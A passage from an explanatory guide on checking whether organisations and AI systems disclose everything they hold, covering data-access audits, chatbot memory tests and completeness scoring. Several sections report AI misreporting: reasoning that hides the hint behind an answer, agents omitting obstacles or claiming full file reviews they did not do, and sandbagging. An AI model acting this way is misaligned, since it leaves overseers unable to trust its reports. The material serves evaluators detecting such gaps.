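The change over time is also hard to explain by inexperience alone. Kröger and colleagues got acceptable responses in 15 per cent of cases in the first round, 53 per cent in 2018 and 41 per cent in 2019. A response was acceptable if the vendor sent the data or could credibly explain that it no longer stored them. The early rise is partly due to wording, because the first request was informal while the later ones cited the law and warned of a complaint. But the rate fell after 2018 even though vendors had had another year to learn the procedure, and fading attention to the new law may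 have been the reason.

Many of the bad answers are probably due to incompetence and a smaller number to deliberate avoidance, though no study has measured the split. To learn which is more likely in a particular organisation, an evaluator can change what it stands to lose while keeping the task equally difficult. The offer of publicity was roughly this kind of test, since it took about as much effort to read as an access request. The evaluator could also ask for two items from the same database, one harmless and one embarrassing. If the organisation returns only the harmless one, a failure to search is unlikely to be the reason.

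### Unstated hints and unreported obstacles

The same approach works better on an AI model, because an evaluator can run the model again with one thing changed. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Readers often take these steps as an account of how the model reached its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the written reasoning should have mentioned the hint. The researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

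On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

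Despite these omissions, the reasoning usually contained an argument for the chosen answer, so the explanation looked complete but lacked the decisive part. Only a comparison with the run that had no hint reveals this, because each sentence can pass a check on its own.

However, the hints were easy to use, and a model can adopt a stated answer without writing about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint to use it, its reasoning almost always showed that work. An evaluator can therefore trust written reasoning more to reveal a long calculation than to reveal a small cue that could have changed the answer.

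Reports on completed work have a different weakness, which is that they can leave out obstacles and other problems. The coding agent that had found the password error, for example, left it out of its progress reports. An evaluator can rerun such a task and add an instruction to list every obstacle. If the missing ones then appear, the model was able to report them, and the original instructions were probably part of the reason it left them out. The evaluator also can't assume that a model that behaves better in other ways will report more fully.

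The table matches organisations' replies with their nearest equivalents in AI models. The comparison is an inference and does not appear in the audits.

| Reply from an organisation | Nearest equivalent in an AI model |
|---|---|
| Silence | A report that leaves out a failure or an obstacle |
| Pointer to the privacy policy, or a form letter | A stock statement about what AI models can do or store |
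| Categories in place of data | A mention too brief to be useful |
| Request to specify | A clarifying question |
| Flat denial | A denial that comes from training or instructions |
| Cut-off period | An answer based on a summary after the software has removed the earlier conversation |
| Unreadable file | A full log too long for the supervisor to read |
| Deletion of the account | None |

A model has no real equivalent of deleting an account, demanding an affidavit or letting a link expire, because these are things a company does when handling data. The company that operates a chatbot may still do all of them. A model normally replies within seconds or minutes, so an evaluator also does not need a schedule of reminders.

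Models introduce some new problems. Two employees who look in the same company file should find the same entries, but a model generates its account afresh, so two runs may mention different items, and neither is authoritative. A model can also admit to things that never happened, as in the false confessions described earlier, or underperform so that an ability appears to be absent. An organisation could invent a record too, but the audits above include no such case.

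### When silence is informative

Economists have studied when it is reasonable to treat silence as bad news. The basic argument comes from Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. Suppose every software vendor has taken a security test and holds a certificate of its score, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. A vendor can show its certificate or say nothing, but it can't forge one. Buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect.

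If all the vendors stayed silent, buyers would expect a score of 50, so vendors with more than 50 would do better to show their certificates. Buyers would then expect the remaining silent vendors to average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too, and buyers would lower their estimate again. This would continue until every vendor with a score above zero had disclosed. It would happen without a law requiring disclosure, as long as buyers assume the worst about vendors who stay silent.

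Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, pointed out that the argument fails if some parties have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. If a quarter of the vendors never took the test, buyers can't tell them from vendors hiding a low score. The price buyers offer a silent vendor then no longer falls to zero, and vendors with low scores can pass as untested.

The point at which the process stops can be calculated. Let scores run from 0 to 1, let *p* be the share of untested vendors, and let *t* be the score below which a tested vendor stays silent. A vendor with exactly that score gets the same price either way, so *t* must equal the average score buyers expect of a silent vendor:

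*t* = [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*t*²/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*]

Tested vendors stay silent if they score below *t* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*), where *p* is the share of vendors that are untested. When a quarter are untested, *t* is one third, and half of the silent vendors are withholding a score. When only 1 per cent are untested, *t* falls to about 0.09, and 90 per cent of the silent vendors are withholding a score. An asker can therefore infer more from silence when she is more confident that the other side has the information.

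People do not always infer that withheld information is unfavourable. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which senders often withheld unfavourable information and receivers were not sceptical enough about the omission.

The argument also works only if a company faces consequences for staying silent, and a customer who suspects it of withholding her data can rarely impose any. Herrmann and Lindemann tried to create such a consequence by threatening to notify the regulator. After the threat, 74 per cent of German vendors had answered satisfactorily, compared with 43 per cent of all vendors, and the researchers suggest that foreign companies had less to fear from a German authority. But German vendors had already done better before the threat, with 44 per cent against 22, so fear of the regulator is at most part of the explanation.

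Several checks described above make it harder for a vendor to claim ignorance. The offer of publicity showed that a vendor read its email, and the recorded traffic showed that it had received the data.

With an AI model, the evaluator often cannot rule out ignorance, because she does not know what the weights contain. Nor can she assume that the model will anticipate how she interprets its silence, as the vendors in the theory do. Training could create a similar pressure to disclose by penalising reports that omit obstacles, but only if the grader knows there was an obstacle. The evaluator can ensure there is a known obstacle by removing a file that the task requires. If the log shows that the agent tried to open the file and got an error, but the agent leaves this out of its report, then it had the information and did not disclose it.

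## Building an independent record to compare the answer with

An evaluator who removes a file from an agent's task knows of one obstacle that the agent's report should mention. To check a whole disclosure, she needs a longer list of what the system holds, compiled without relying on what the system reports. She can generate the data herself, by opening an account and logging everything she does with it. Or she can observe what the system collects, by recording the data that an app reads from her phone or sends over the internet. Researchers have used both methods on online services, sometimes together.

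### Automated accounts on three video platforms

For *Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer*, researchers opened accounts on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and had a program operate them. The program moved the mouse, pressed keys and found the like button by analysing the image on the screen. In each session it watched 20 to 25 short videos for 15 to 60 seconds each and liked some at random. It completed nearly thirty sessions on each platform between October and December 2024.

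The browser logged all its traffic with the platform's servers, and this log was the independent record. The researchers then requested data download packages for the same accounts and compared each session with the package closest to it in time. They counted how many of the logged views and likes the package contained and checked whether the dates and the video or author names matched.

TikTok's packages contained all the logged activity, and YouTube's contained 99.5 per cent. Instagram's contained everything from the home feed but left out the videos the account had watched in the separate "reels" feed, even though they included its likes on those videos. The likes prove that Instagram had connected the account with particular reels, but not that it keeps a list of the reels each person views. It seems likely that it does, because knowing what people watch helps it choose what to show them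 next.

These figures describe only recent activity. Instagram's packages listed at most two weeks of viewing, so anything older was missing no matter how well the recent entries matched the log.

The researchers also requested packages repeatedly for the same account to check whether later packages still contained the earlier entries. They waited a week between requests to Instagram and TikTok, and a month between requests to YouTube, which might have blocked them if they had asked more often. All of TikTok's entries remained. On Instagram, 6 per cent of the likes disappeared between the third package and the fourth, and the viewing history covered from 6 to 13 days. On YouTube, 12 per cent of the entries in the first package were missing from the third. About 62 per cent of the missing entries were advertisements, and the rest were videos no longer on the platform.

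Someone who requests her data only once can't see such losses. They count as omissions only if YouTube still had the entries, and the packages can't show whether it did. An evaluator should keep her own log and every package she receives, because later packages may lack entries that earlier ones included.

The test used one automated account per platform, so some peculiarity of that account could explain the results. To see how much packages vary, the researchers also collected them from 80 real users in eight countries. Instagram users tended to get about 6 or 13 days of viewing history. Among 49 people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, some got about 180 days and others about 455, and the length differed even between users in the same country. The researchers had no logs for these people, so they could not measure how complete the packages were. But another user might receive a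 much shorter history than the test account did, so TikTok's perfect score might not hold for everyone.

The platform's own screens are another easy source for the record, and an evaluator should save them before the request anyway. All three apps showed users how much time they spent in them, but none of the packages included this. YouTube's package left out likes, which users can see in the app, although Google's wider package includes them.

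### Recording what apps collect

A log of what a user does will miss data that an app collects without her entering it, such as her location or her phone's identifiers. Samarin, Kothari and colleagues (*Lessons in VCR Repair*, 2023) looked for such data in the traffic of 109 popular Android apps. They chose apps whose privacy policies mentioned the CCPA, to avoid troubling companies that had no duty to reply.

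The researchers installed each app on a phone with a modified version of Android that logged all network traffic and could decrypt it. They used each app for 15 to 20 minutes and entered invented names, addresses and telephone numbers. If they had entered real details, they could not have told whether a company got the data during the test, before it or from somebody else. They then searched the traffic for the invented details and the phone's identifiers, including scrambled versions of both, and sent each developer a "right to know" request.

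Of the 109 developers, 69 replied with data, and 55 of these had collected identifiers that they did not disclose. Location data went undisclosed in 21 cases, and readings from sensors such as the accelerometer in 18. Only nine developers disclosed everything the researchers had seen their apps collect. Another eight replied that they held no data, but seven of their apps had collected at least the phone's advertising ID (a number that lets advertisers recognise the device), and one of these had also collected precise GPS coordinates. Samarin and colleagues call their counts a lower bound because the apps may have collected data that the traffic analysis did not detect.

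They also compared the traffic with each app's privacy policy. Of the 75 apps that collected identifiers, 74 had a policy that said so, but only 22 developers mentioned identifiers in their replies. Of the 38 apps that collected location data, 36 had a policy that said so, but only six developers mentioned it in their replies. A policy is easier to get right, because it describes in broad categories what the company may collect from anyone. Still, most of these companies had already published that they collect location data, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they left it out. It is more likely that many developers use automated tools that pull the reply from a customer database, which would contain an email address but perhaps not an advertising ID.

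*RADS-Checker* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) recorded data on the phone itself. It used Frida, a tool for altering programs while they run, to insert a script into each app. The script logged every call to any of 26 Android functions that return personal data. The functions covered ten categories of data, including IP address, location, type of network connection, the SIM card's country and several device identifiers.

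The researchers tried to obtain their data from 400 apps, half from a European app store and half from a Chinese one, and received 72 copies, one of which was complete. Nearly half of the copies lacked more than 80 per cent of the categories of data that the app had read. Location was correct in 8 of 29 cases, and the type of network connection was correct in 1 of 70.

The comparison was strict, which probably explains some of these low figures. For the most common file formats, a program searched the copy for labels it expected, such as "Longitude", so it could miss data under an unusual label. A value also had to match the one recorded on the phone. If a company returned an IP address from a different day, Li and colleagues counted the address as missing. Their missing rate therefore includes some errors as well as omissions. An evaluator can separate the two by recording whether each item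 is absent or present with a different value.

### From collection to storage

A record of collected data does not establish what the company holds. A function call on the phone shows only that the app read a value, which it may never have sent anywhere. For example, the app might check the type of network connection to decide how sharp a video should be. Network traffic shows that the value left the phone, but not that the company kept it.

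The value may also have gone to a different company. Samarin and colleagues found 49 apps that collected the advertising ID without disclosing it, and 43 of them sent it to third parties, so some developers may never have had a copy. The researchers still counted the ID as collected by the developer, because California holds businesses responsible for data that others collect through their apps.

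The objection is weaker under some laws than others. The CCPA's right to know covers what a business has collected, and traffic is fairly direct evidence of that. The GDPR's right of access covers data "undergoing processing", so a company that deletes an address within seconds may have nothing to hand over. An evaluator who wants to know what a system holds should treat intercepted data as data it might hold and look for signs that the company kept them.

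The best sign that a company still has an item is that its service still displays or uses it. If a playlist is missing from the package but still on the screen, the company cannot have deleted it. Other items leave weaker traces, such as the advertisements that Otto kept sending. If an item leaves no trace, she can ask the company about it directly, including whether it has been deleted. Schiphol gave its most useful answer to a question like this. She should classify an item as "collected, storage unknown" until she has such evidence.

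### Records for an AI system

None of these audits tested an AI model, but an evaluator can apply the same approach to one. An evaluator who works for the developer or operator can often get better records than an outsider could get from a phone. The table lists the main records. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt a model to a task.

| Record | What it contains | What it may miss |
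|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | Every message between the user and the model | Text that the software added out of the user's sight |
| Tool log | Every command, file change and error in a task | The agent's reasons for a choice |
| Saved memory | The notes kept about a user between conversations | Older chats that the software can also search |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions | Memory notes, dates or documents added later |
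| Fine-tuning data | The examples used in the additional training | Whatever the model had already learned |
| Training corpus | The text used in the original training | Conclusions that no single document states |

The software should write the logs, because a log that the model writes is another account that needs checking. An agent that can edit files should not have access to where the software keeps the logs.

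The distinction between collection and storage applies here too. A conversation log records what the model received, but not which messages were still in the context after the software summarised the earlier ones. The simplest solution is to save the exact text the software sends to the model for each reply.

This also catches text that is missing from the operator's prompt file. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described how ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of a user's past conversations and inserted it into each new one. He passed on a prompt that asks for this summary word for word under its own headings, such as "Helpful User Insights". A user can learn a good deal from the answer, but it is still the model's output, and she can't compare it with the inserted text as OpenAI could.

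Fine-tuning data are harder to use, even though the developer has a full list of the examples. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 emails from customers. The model may have learned only some of the details in them, so the evaluator can't assume that it knows everything in the emails. To reduce this uncertainty, she can ask the model about 100 customers whose emails were in the training set and 100 whose emails were not. If the model gives correct details much more often for the first group, it has learned something about those customers, and an answer that it has no customer data is false. If there is no difference, the model may still have learned details that the questions failed to bring out.

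### Audits of chatbot memory

Saved memory is the part of an AI system that most resembles a company database, and two teams have audited it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes its record from ChatGPT data that 80 people requested from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated to the researchers. At the time, ChatGPT used an internal tool to save memories, and the exported conversations contained a line for each use. The researchers searched for these lines and followed the links back to the message that had led to each one. They recovered 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

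ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of the entries without a detectable request to remember something, so a user who lists only what she asked it to remember will have a very short record. The content was mostly faithful, with 84 per cent of entries based directly on what the user had said.

This method may not work on newer versions. In 2026 OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a system that builds memories by combining information from past conversations. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the system works in the background and updates what it has saved, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. A memory written this way may leave no record in any conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the memory summary page may not include everything ChatGPT remembers. ChatGPT can list the sources that contributed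 to a personalised answer, but OpenAI's help pages warn that this list may also be incomplete.

Like the researchers with the automated video accounts, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) generated their own data in *FORGETMENOT*. They invented two people with about 83 attributes each, from diet and home town to health and debts. They chose values that were plausible but rare, so that if an assistant later produced one, it had most likely come from the account rather than general knowledge. They then talked to the free versions of five assistants as these people, in about 13 sessions of 10 to 14 turns. They mentioned the attributes during ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, and never asked the assistants to remember anything.

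Next they deleted the chat history, so that only saved memory remained, and looked for the attributes in three ways. They read the memory page if the assistant had one, asked "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each attribute separately. The table shows how many of the 83 attributes each method found at least once, with counts converted from the study's percentages.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Separate questions |
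|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 |

On average, the separate questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page did, and 19 points more than the general question did. For ChatGPT, the general question revealed fewer than half of the attributes that the separate questions did.

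No single method found every attribute. Claude's memory page and the separate questions each found 21, but all three methods together found 26. Repeating the tests also revealed more. The researchers ran each test three times, and only 35 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to the separate questions contained the attribute asked about, but 71 per cent of the attributes appeared in at least one answer. Someone who asked each question once would probably have missed many of them.

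Jarin and colleagues treat the combined findings of the three methods as the total that an assistant had stored. That total is a minimum, because two of the methods rely on the assistant's own answers and the company controls what the memory page shows. The only fully independent record in the study is the list of invented attributes, which shows what the assistants received. The gap between ChatGPT's 33 and 59 is good evidence that the memory page is incomplete. But the study does not show whether ChatGPT failed to save the attributes that never came up, or saved them and did not produce them.

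The researchers also collected their data only in June and July 2026, while OpenAI was introducing the new memory system, first to paying American subscribers and later to free users. The free ChatGPT accounts may therefore have changed systems during the test.

### Fifty facts in ten sessions

An evaluator can run a smaller version of this test on any assistant with memory. She opens a new account and invents 50 facts about its supposed owner. The facts should be unusual enough that the assistant is unlikely to guess them, such as an allergy to lupin flour rather than a liking for coffee. She then puts these planted items into the system to see whether it discloses them.

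She mentions five facts in each of ten sessions, most in passing and a few with an explicit request to remember them. For each fact, she writes down the wording, the date and whether she asked the assistant to save it. If a later message changes a fact, such as when her character moves house, she marks the old version as replaced.

After the last session she copies the memory page and downloads the account data, which include the conversations. She needs to do this before deleting anything, because OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says an export cannot bring back deleted chats.

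Then she starts a new conversation and asks for everything. iPhone Life's *How to Do a Full Data Extraction from ChatGPT* suggests a good prompt. It asks for every stored memory and anything learned from past conversations, lists the main kinds of information, and tells the assistant not to summarise, group or omit entries. It ends by asking whether the list is complete. That question does no harm, but a "yes" isn't evidence that the list is complete, because it is part of the account she is testing.

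She compares the reply with her list by meaning, because the assistant may have reworded a fact or changed its tense. She checks the memory page for any missing facts, then asks about each one separately. The question should name the kind of fact without giving the answer, as in "Do you remember what I'm allergic to?" If she mentions lupin, she tells the assistant about the allergy again, and it may save that fact. She asks each question in several separate conversations.

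Suppose the results look like this.

| Where the fact appears | Number of facts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| In the reply | 22 | The assistant disclosed them |
| On the memory page but not in the reply | 7 | The system had saved them and the reply left them out |
| Only in answers to separate questions | 9 | The system had access to them and the reply left them out |
| Nowhere | 12 | The system never saved them, or did not produce them |

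The reply left out at least 16 facts that the system had. The other 12 missing facts are like intercepted data that may or may not have been kept, because she hasn't shown that the system had them. The reply therefore contains 22 of the 50 facts she told the assistant, or 22 of the 38 she has shown it to have. She should report both fractions, though a later section explains how to turn such counts into a score.

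The nine facts in the third row could have come from saved memory or from old conversations that the software can search. To find out which, she can delete the conversations and ask again, as Jarin and colleagues did. Until she deletes them, the company has all 50 facts in its transcripts, so a reply that claims to cover everything the company holds would be missing 28. If she asked only about saved memory, the reply might be missing far fewer.

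She also needs to rule out lucky guesses, which she can do by asking the same questions in a second new account that has never received the facts. If the blood group is also right there, the first account's answer is weak evidence of memory. As with confessions, she should also ask about things she knows to be absent.

Even a perfect result would apply only to the facts she planted. In ten sessions she also reveals things not on her list, such as the hours she is online and how well she spells. To estimate how much the reply leaves out beyond her 50 facts, she needs the methods in the section on planted items.

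### Inferences and pretraining

A system may also hold conclusions that the user never stated. Dash and colleagues found psychological information in 52 per cent of the memory entries they studied, including one about a user's fear of failure, particularly in career decisions. If a reply leaves out such an entry, the user's log of facts won't reveal the omission. The automated video accounts had the same limit. TikTok and Instagram included inferred interests in their packages and YouTube did not, but a log of the videos watched can't show which interests a platform inferred.

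The evaluator can provoke an inference and look for its effects. She might mention night shifts, hospital wards and sore feet over several sessions without naming a job, and then ask for gift ideas. If the system suggests presents for a nurse, it has inferred the job. But it may have done so on the spot, from notes about shifts and wards, without any saved note containing the word "nurse", so its list of saved notes could be complete without that word. She would have to decide in advance whether her request covers conclusions that the system can readily draw.

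A log of someone's conversations with an assistant won't list what the model learned in pretraining, its original training on a very large body of text. This is a problem mainly for real people and subjects. For example, the assistant may have learned facts from a journalist's articles long before she opened an account. Testing with an invented person avoids the problem, since the model has never read anything about her.

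Searching the training text helps a little. Most developers don't let outsiders do this, but a few publish their text, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. A search for the journalist's name would miss an article that calls her only "the paper's Leeds court reporter", and it could miss a misspelling or a translation. OpenAI conceded a similar limit when it searched its data for a Dutch complainant. A match also doesn't prove that the model knows what the document says, because a model does not learn every sentence it is trained on.

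An evaluator can draw questions from the model's training text. Each correct answer shows that the model knows the fact, but a wrong answer or a refusal doesn't show that it doesn't. To learn whether a method can bring out facts that a model knows but doesn't disclose, researchers try it on test models in which they have planted a secret.

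## Scoring how complete an answer is

The assistant in the fifty-fact test disclosed 22 facts, which is 44 per cent of the facts the evaluator told it and 58 per cent of those she confirmed it knew. An auditor who only sorts replies into complete and incomplete would call this one incomplete, while one who checks whether a reply mentions each kind of information might give it a perfect score. Researchers have scored answers in at least six ways, and a company or model could do well on any one of them while leaving out the most important information.

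### Verdicts and checklists

The simplest score rates the reply as a whole. For its April 2026 analysis, noyb took the access requests connected with its cases since 2018, kept at most two per company, and sorted the remaining 121 into three groups. Companies answered 16.5 per cent (about 20) satisfactorily and 53.7 per cent (about 65) incompletely, and left almost 30 per cent (about 36) unanswered.

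The limit of two stops one large company from dominating the figures. But noyb is an advocacy group and drew the requests from its own cases, which may overrepresent incomplete answers because people whose requests go well have less reason to bring a case. noyb suggests the opposite bias, since its complainants had lawyers and could send repeated follow-ups, which may have got them fuller answers. The size of both effects is unknown.

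A verdict is easy to understand, but it treats a reply that lacks one field the same as a reply that lacks nearly everything. A company therefore gains nothing by disclosing more unless it discloses enough to reach the threshold. The note on noyb's method does not give that threshold.

A checklist judges each part of an answer separately, as with the four sub-questions that Mahieu and colleagues put to Dutch organisations. Similarly, in *A Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising after the GDPR*, Urban, Tatang and colleagues asked 38 companies that track people across websites what data they stored, where they got the data, whether they used it for profiling and with whom they shared it. In the first round, in June 2018, 21 companies answered the question about what data they stored, but only six answered the question about sources, nine about profiling and seven about sharing.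 Three months later, the second round's results were no better for the last three questions.

Such counts show which subjects companies avoid, but a false answer counts the same as a true one. One company wrote that it did no profiling, although its privacy policy mentioned profiling. Many answers about data and sources referred to the privacy policy or repeated parts of it, so a company could fill in a whole checklist without looking up anyone's records.

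Urban and colleagues therefore also compared what companies disclosed with the researchers' own log and with the companies' privacy policies. Three companies sent lists of the websites on which they had tracked the researchers' browser, and all three lists matched the log. All but one company disclosed less than its privacy policy said it might collect, which is weaker evidence of an omission than a mismatch with the log would be.

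*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a much longer checklist, scoring 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average was about 41 points, and scores ranged from 14 to 95. Several indicators require only the five largest sources of a type of data, so a company can earn the point without mentioning the sixth. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the fall doesn't cleanly measure how much less companies disclose, because the researchers had since added new companies and rewritten the indicators to require more specific information. Some companies did stop publishing facts they had published before.

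### Categories and ratings

Another method is to count how many categories of data a reply covers. The score depends on which categories are counted, as *GDPR* (Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues, 2020) shows. The researchers opened accounts, mostly on popular websites, used them for a while and sent 326 access requests, of which 212 brought back data. The replies contained the details entered at sign-up, so nearly all of them would have scored full marks if that were the only category. Every online shop also returned the purchase history, but only one returned the searches.

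Bufalieri and colleagues judged the replies informally against what they had done on the sites and what the privacy policies said. They did not calculate a completeness score, and left a fuller analysis to future work. They also found a useful check that needs no log. The GDPR gives people a right to data portability, which entitles them to a machine-readable copy of the data they provided. Where the researchers used both this right and the right of access on the same organisation, the portability export contained much more, including details of each session and the user's operating system. The organisation plainly held those details when it left them out of its reply to the access request.

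The person who made the request can also rate the reply. For *Human-GDPR Interaction* (2022), Bowyer, Holt and colleagues helped ten people send 41 requests, of which 32 returned data. The participants judged all 32 replies incomplete. When they rated each kind of data separately, they judged 22 per cent of cases complete. The figure was 55 per cent for data they had supplied themselves and zero for information on how the company had used and shared their data.

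These participants had reviewed their rights and the companies' privacy policies with a researcher, which most people never do. One of them thought a reply "seemed reasonable" until she compared it with her request. Without that comparison, a rating may mostly reflect how well the company presents the data. Urban, Pohlmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Subject Access Requests*, showed 490 people several kinds of disclosed data. About three-quarters said they understood a list of inferred interests and found it helpful, while 39 per cent found raw technical data helpful. The survey did not ask about completeness, but it suggests that a short, readable list of interests could please people more than the full log behind it.

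### One answer, several scores

The remaining methods compare the items in two lists, the independent record *R* and the account *A*. Here, |*R*| means the number of items in *R*, *R* ∩ *A* means the items in both lists, and *R* ∪ *A* means the items in at least one of them.

- Recall = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|, the share of the record that the account discloses.
- Precision = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A*|, the share of the account that is in the record.
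- Jaccard similarity = |*A* ∩ *R*| / |*A* ∪ *R*|, the overlap as a share of everything in either list.

Suppose the record has 50 items in five categories. The answer names all five categories and gives 30 items, of which 27 are in the record. The two lists together contain 50 + 30 − 27 = 53 different items. The evaluator's checklist consists of a copy of the data, the purpose, the recipients, the source and the storage period, and the answer covers the first two.

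| Method | Score | How to score well and still leave things out |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way verdict | Incomplete | Send a tidy file to someone who has no record to compare it with |
| Checklist | 2 of 5 (40%) | Put a general sentence from the privacy policy under each heading |
| Category coverage | 5 of 5 (100%) | Give one harmless item in each category |
| Recall | 27 of 50 (54%) | Disclose what a user could have logged and omit what the system inferred |
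| Precision | 27 of 30 (90%) | Give a single item that is certainly right |
| Jaccard similarity | 27 of 53 (51%) | Match the likely log and add nothing else |
| Asker's rating | Depends on the asker | Present a short list attractively |

Even the checklist score is debatable, because the copy of the data is incomplete. An evaluator who gives no credit for a partial copy would score the answer 1 out of 5.

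Precision measures how much of the answer is in the record, which is different from how much of it is correct. The three items outside the record may be inventions or true items the evaluator did not know about. If she checks them and finds them true, the whole answer is correct even though its precision is 90 per cent.

Jaccard similarity works poorly when the record is only part of what the system holds. Suppose a company discloses 500 true items, including all 50 in the record. Recall is 100 per cent, but precision and Jaccard similarity are both 10 per cent, so the company gets a worse score for being more open. Jaccard similarity also doesn't show whether an answer omitted items or added them. An answer that gave all 50 items and 48 others would score 50 of 98, or 51 per cent, the same as the answer that left out 23.

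Nor does it add any information to the other two scores. Dividing the size of the combined list by the number of shared items gives:

1 / Jaccard = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

Checking a disclosure against a record works better when the record covers everything the disclosure should contain. *Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer* used this method to check correctness on automated accounts whose every action the researchers had logged. Even there, Instagram's viewing history scored 91 per cent, although the disclosure contained all the logged activity from the home feed. Some of the accounts that had posted the videos had changed their names or disappeared, and some timestamps differed from the log by up to a minute. An evaluator should look at the items that failed to match before treating a low score as evidence of an omission.

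Recall is the score to report first when measuring completeness, with precision beside it. Recall alone rewards guessing, since a model that lists every common allergy will probably name the right one.

### Why TikTok passes one audit and fails another

*Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer* found that TikTok's data download packages contained 100 per cent of the activity its researchers had logged. Pöhn and colleagues had also compared TikTok's export with their notes and found that it seemed complete. Yet noyb lists TikTok among the companies that failed to answer an access request in full even after several follow-ups.

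The two findings have different denominators. In the automated test, the denominator was the videos a program had watched and liked, perhaps 600 to 700 views and fewer likes. For noyb, it is everything the GDPR entitles a person to, including data the person could not have logged.

According to noyb's *TikTok unlawfully tracks your shopping habits* (2025), TikTok held data on what one user did in other apps, including the dating app Grindr, and disclosed this only after repeated inquiries. TikTok also admitted that its download tool includes only the data the company considers most "relevant". In another complaint, noyb says that TikTok sent part of a user's data in a form that was impossible to understand and answered follow-up questions by repeating its privacy policy. These are a complainant's allegations, but the admission about the download tool would explain how a user's download can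 match a viewing log perfectly and still be incomplete.

The academic audit supports part of noyb's criticism. It found that none of the three platforms properly stated why it collected the data, who received them or how long it would keep them. TikTok's package also covered only about six months of viewing and contained no explanation of why particular advertisements had appeared. TikTok would therefore have failed a checklist of legal requirements in the same study in which it scored 100 per cent for logged activity.

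The researchers found activity from other apps and websites in TikTok's packages, so TikTok would get a tick for that category. But a category can be present and still lack some people's entries, and TikTok may have changed its packages between the two requests. The researchers would not have discovered missing entries through the automated account, because a program ran it in a desktop browser with no dating app to track.

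### Scoring an AI model's account

An evaluator can calculate the same scores for a model's account, but a few changes make them more informative. She should also score the account separately from the work it describes. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can succeed at a task and still describe it inaccurately.

The most important change is to weight items by importance. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared AI agents' reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and found that a report mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions on average. Leaving out many actions is reasonable, because the median session had 59 and a report that mentioned every one would be as long as the log. Unweighted recall was also a poor indicator of which sessions had gone wrong, since it was only about 1.6 percentage points lower where the developer later changed or removed the agent's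 code.

Researchers who evaluate answers to search questions have a method for scoring completeness, which *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes. An assessor lists the facts that a good answer could contain and marks each as "vital" if the answer must have it or "okay" if it is merely good to have. When assessors disagree about a fact's importance, an evaluator can combine their ratings into a finer scale, an approach that *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) traces to 2006.

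Weighted recall is the total weight of the disclosed items divided by the total weight of all items in the record. Suppose an agent takes 60 actions, of which four are vital, such as deleting a file and switching off a failing test. One report mentions those four, and another mentions four routine actions. Both have an unweighted recall of 4 in 60, or 7 per cent. If each vital action has a weight of 14 and each routine action a weight of 1, the total is 112. The first report then scores 56 of 112, or 50 per cent, and the second scores 4 of 112, or 4 per cent.

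The weight of 14 is arbitrary, so reporting recall for the vital items alone is often clearer, here 4 of 4 and 0 of 4. With either method, the evaluator should decide which items are vital before she reads the report, so that she isn't tempted to call an item minor because the report left it out.

She should also distinguish an admitted gap from a denial. A supervisor who learns that the agent skipped three files can read them herself, but a false claim of a full review gives her no reason to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these runs were misleading because the agent claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap.

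*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) applies a similar distinction to medical answers. Its main scale gives one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, nothing for an omission and minus half a point for an error. An evaluator could adapt this by giving half a point for an admitted gap and minus half a point for a denial.

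Suppose she has shown that an assistant holds all 50 items in the worked example. It discloses 27, admits to holding eight notes on health that it will not list, denies having five notes on debts, and does not mention the other ten. The score is 27 + 4 − 2.5 = 28.5 of 50, or 57 per cent. That is higher than the plain recall of 54 per cent because the admissions add more than the false denials subtract. A single total can hide the most worrying part of an answer, so she should also publish the number of items disclosed, admitted, unmentioned and denied.

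An admission that an answer is incomplete should earn credit only if it identifies what is missing. A model could add "this list may be incomplete" to every answer, including complete ones, and the user would learn nothing from it.

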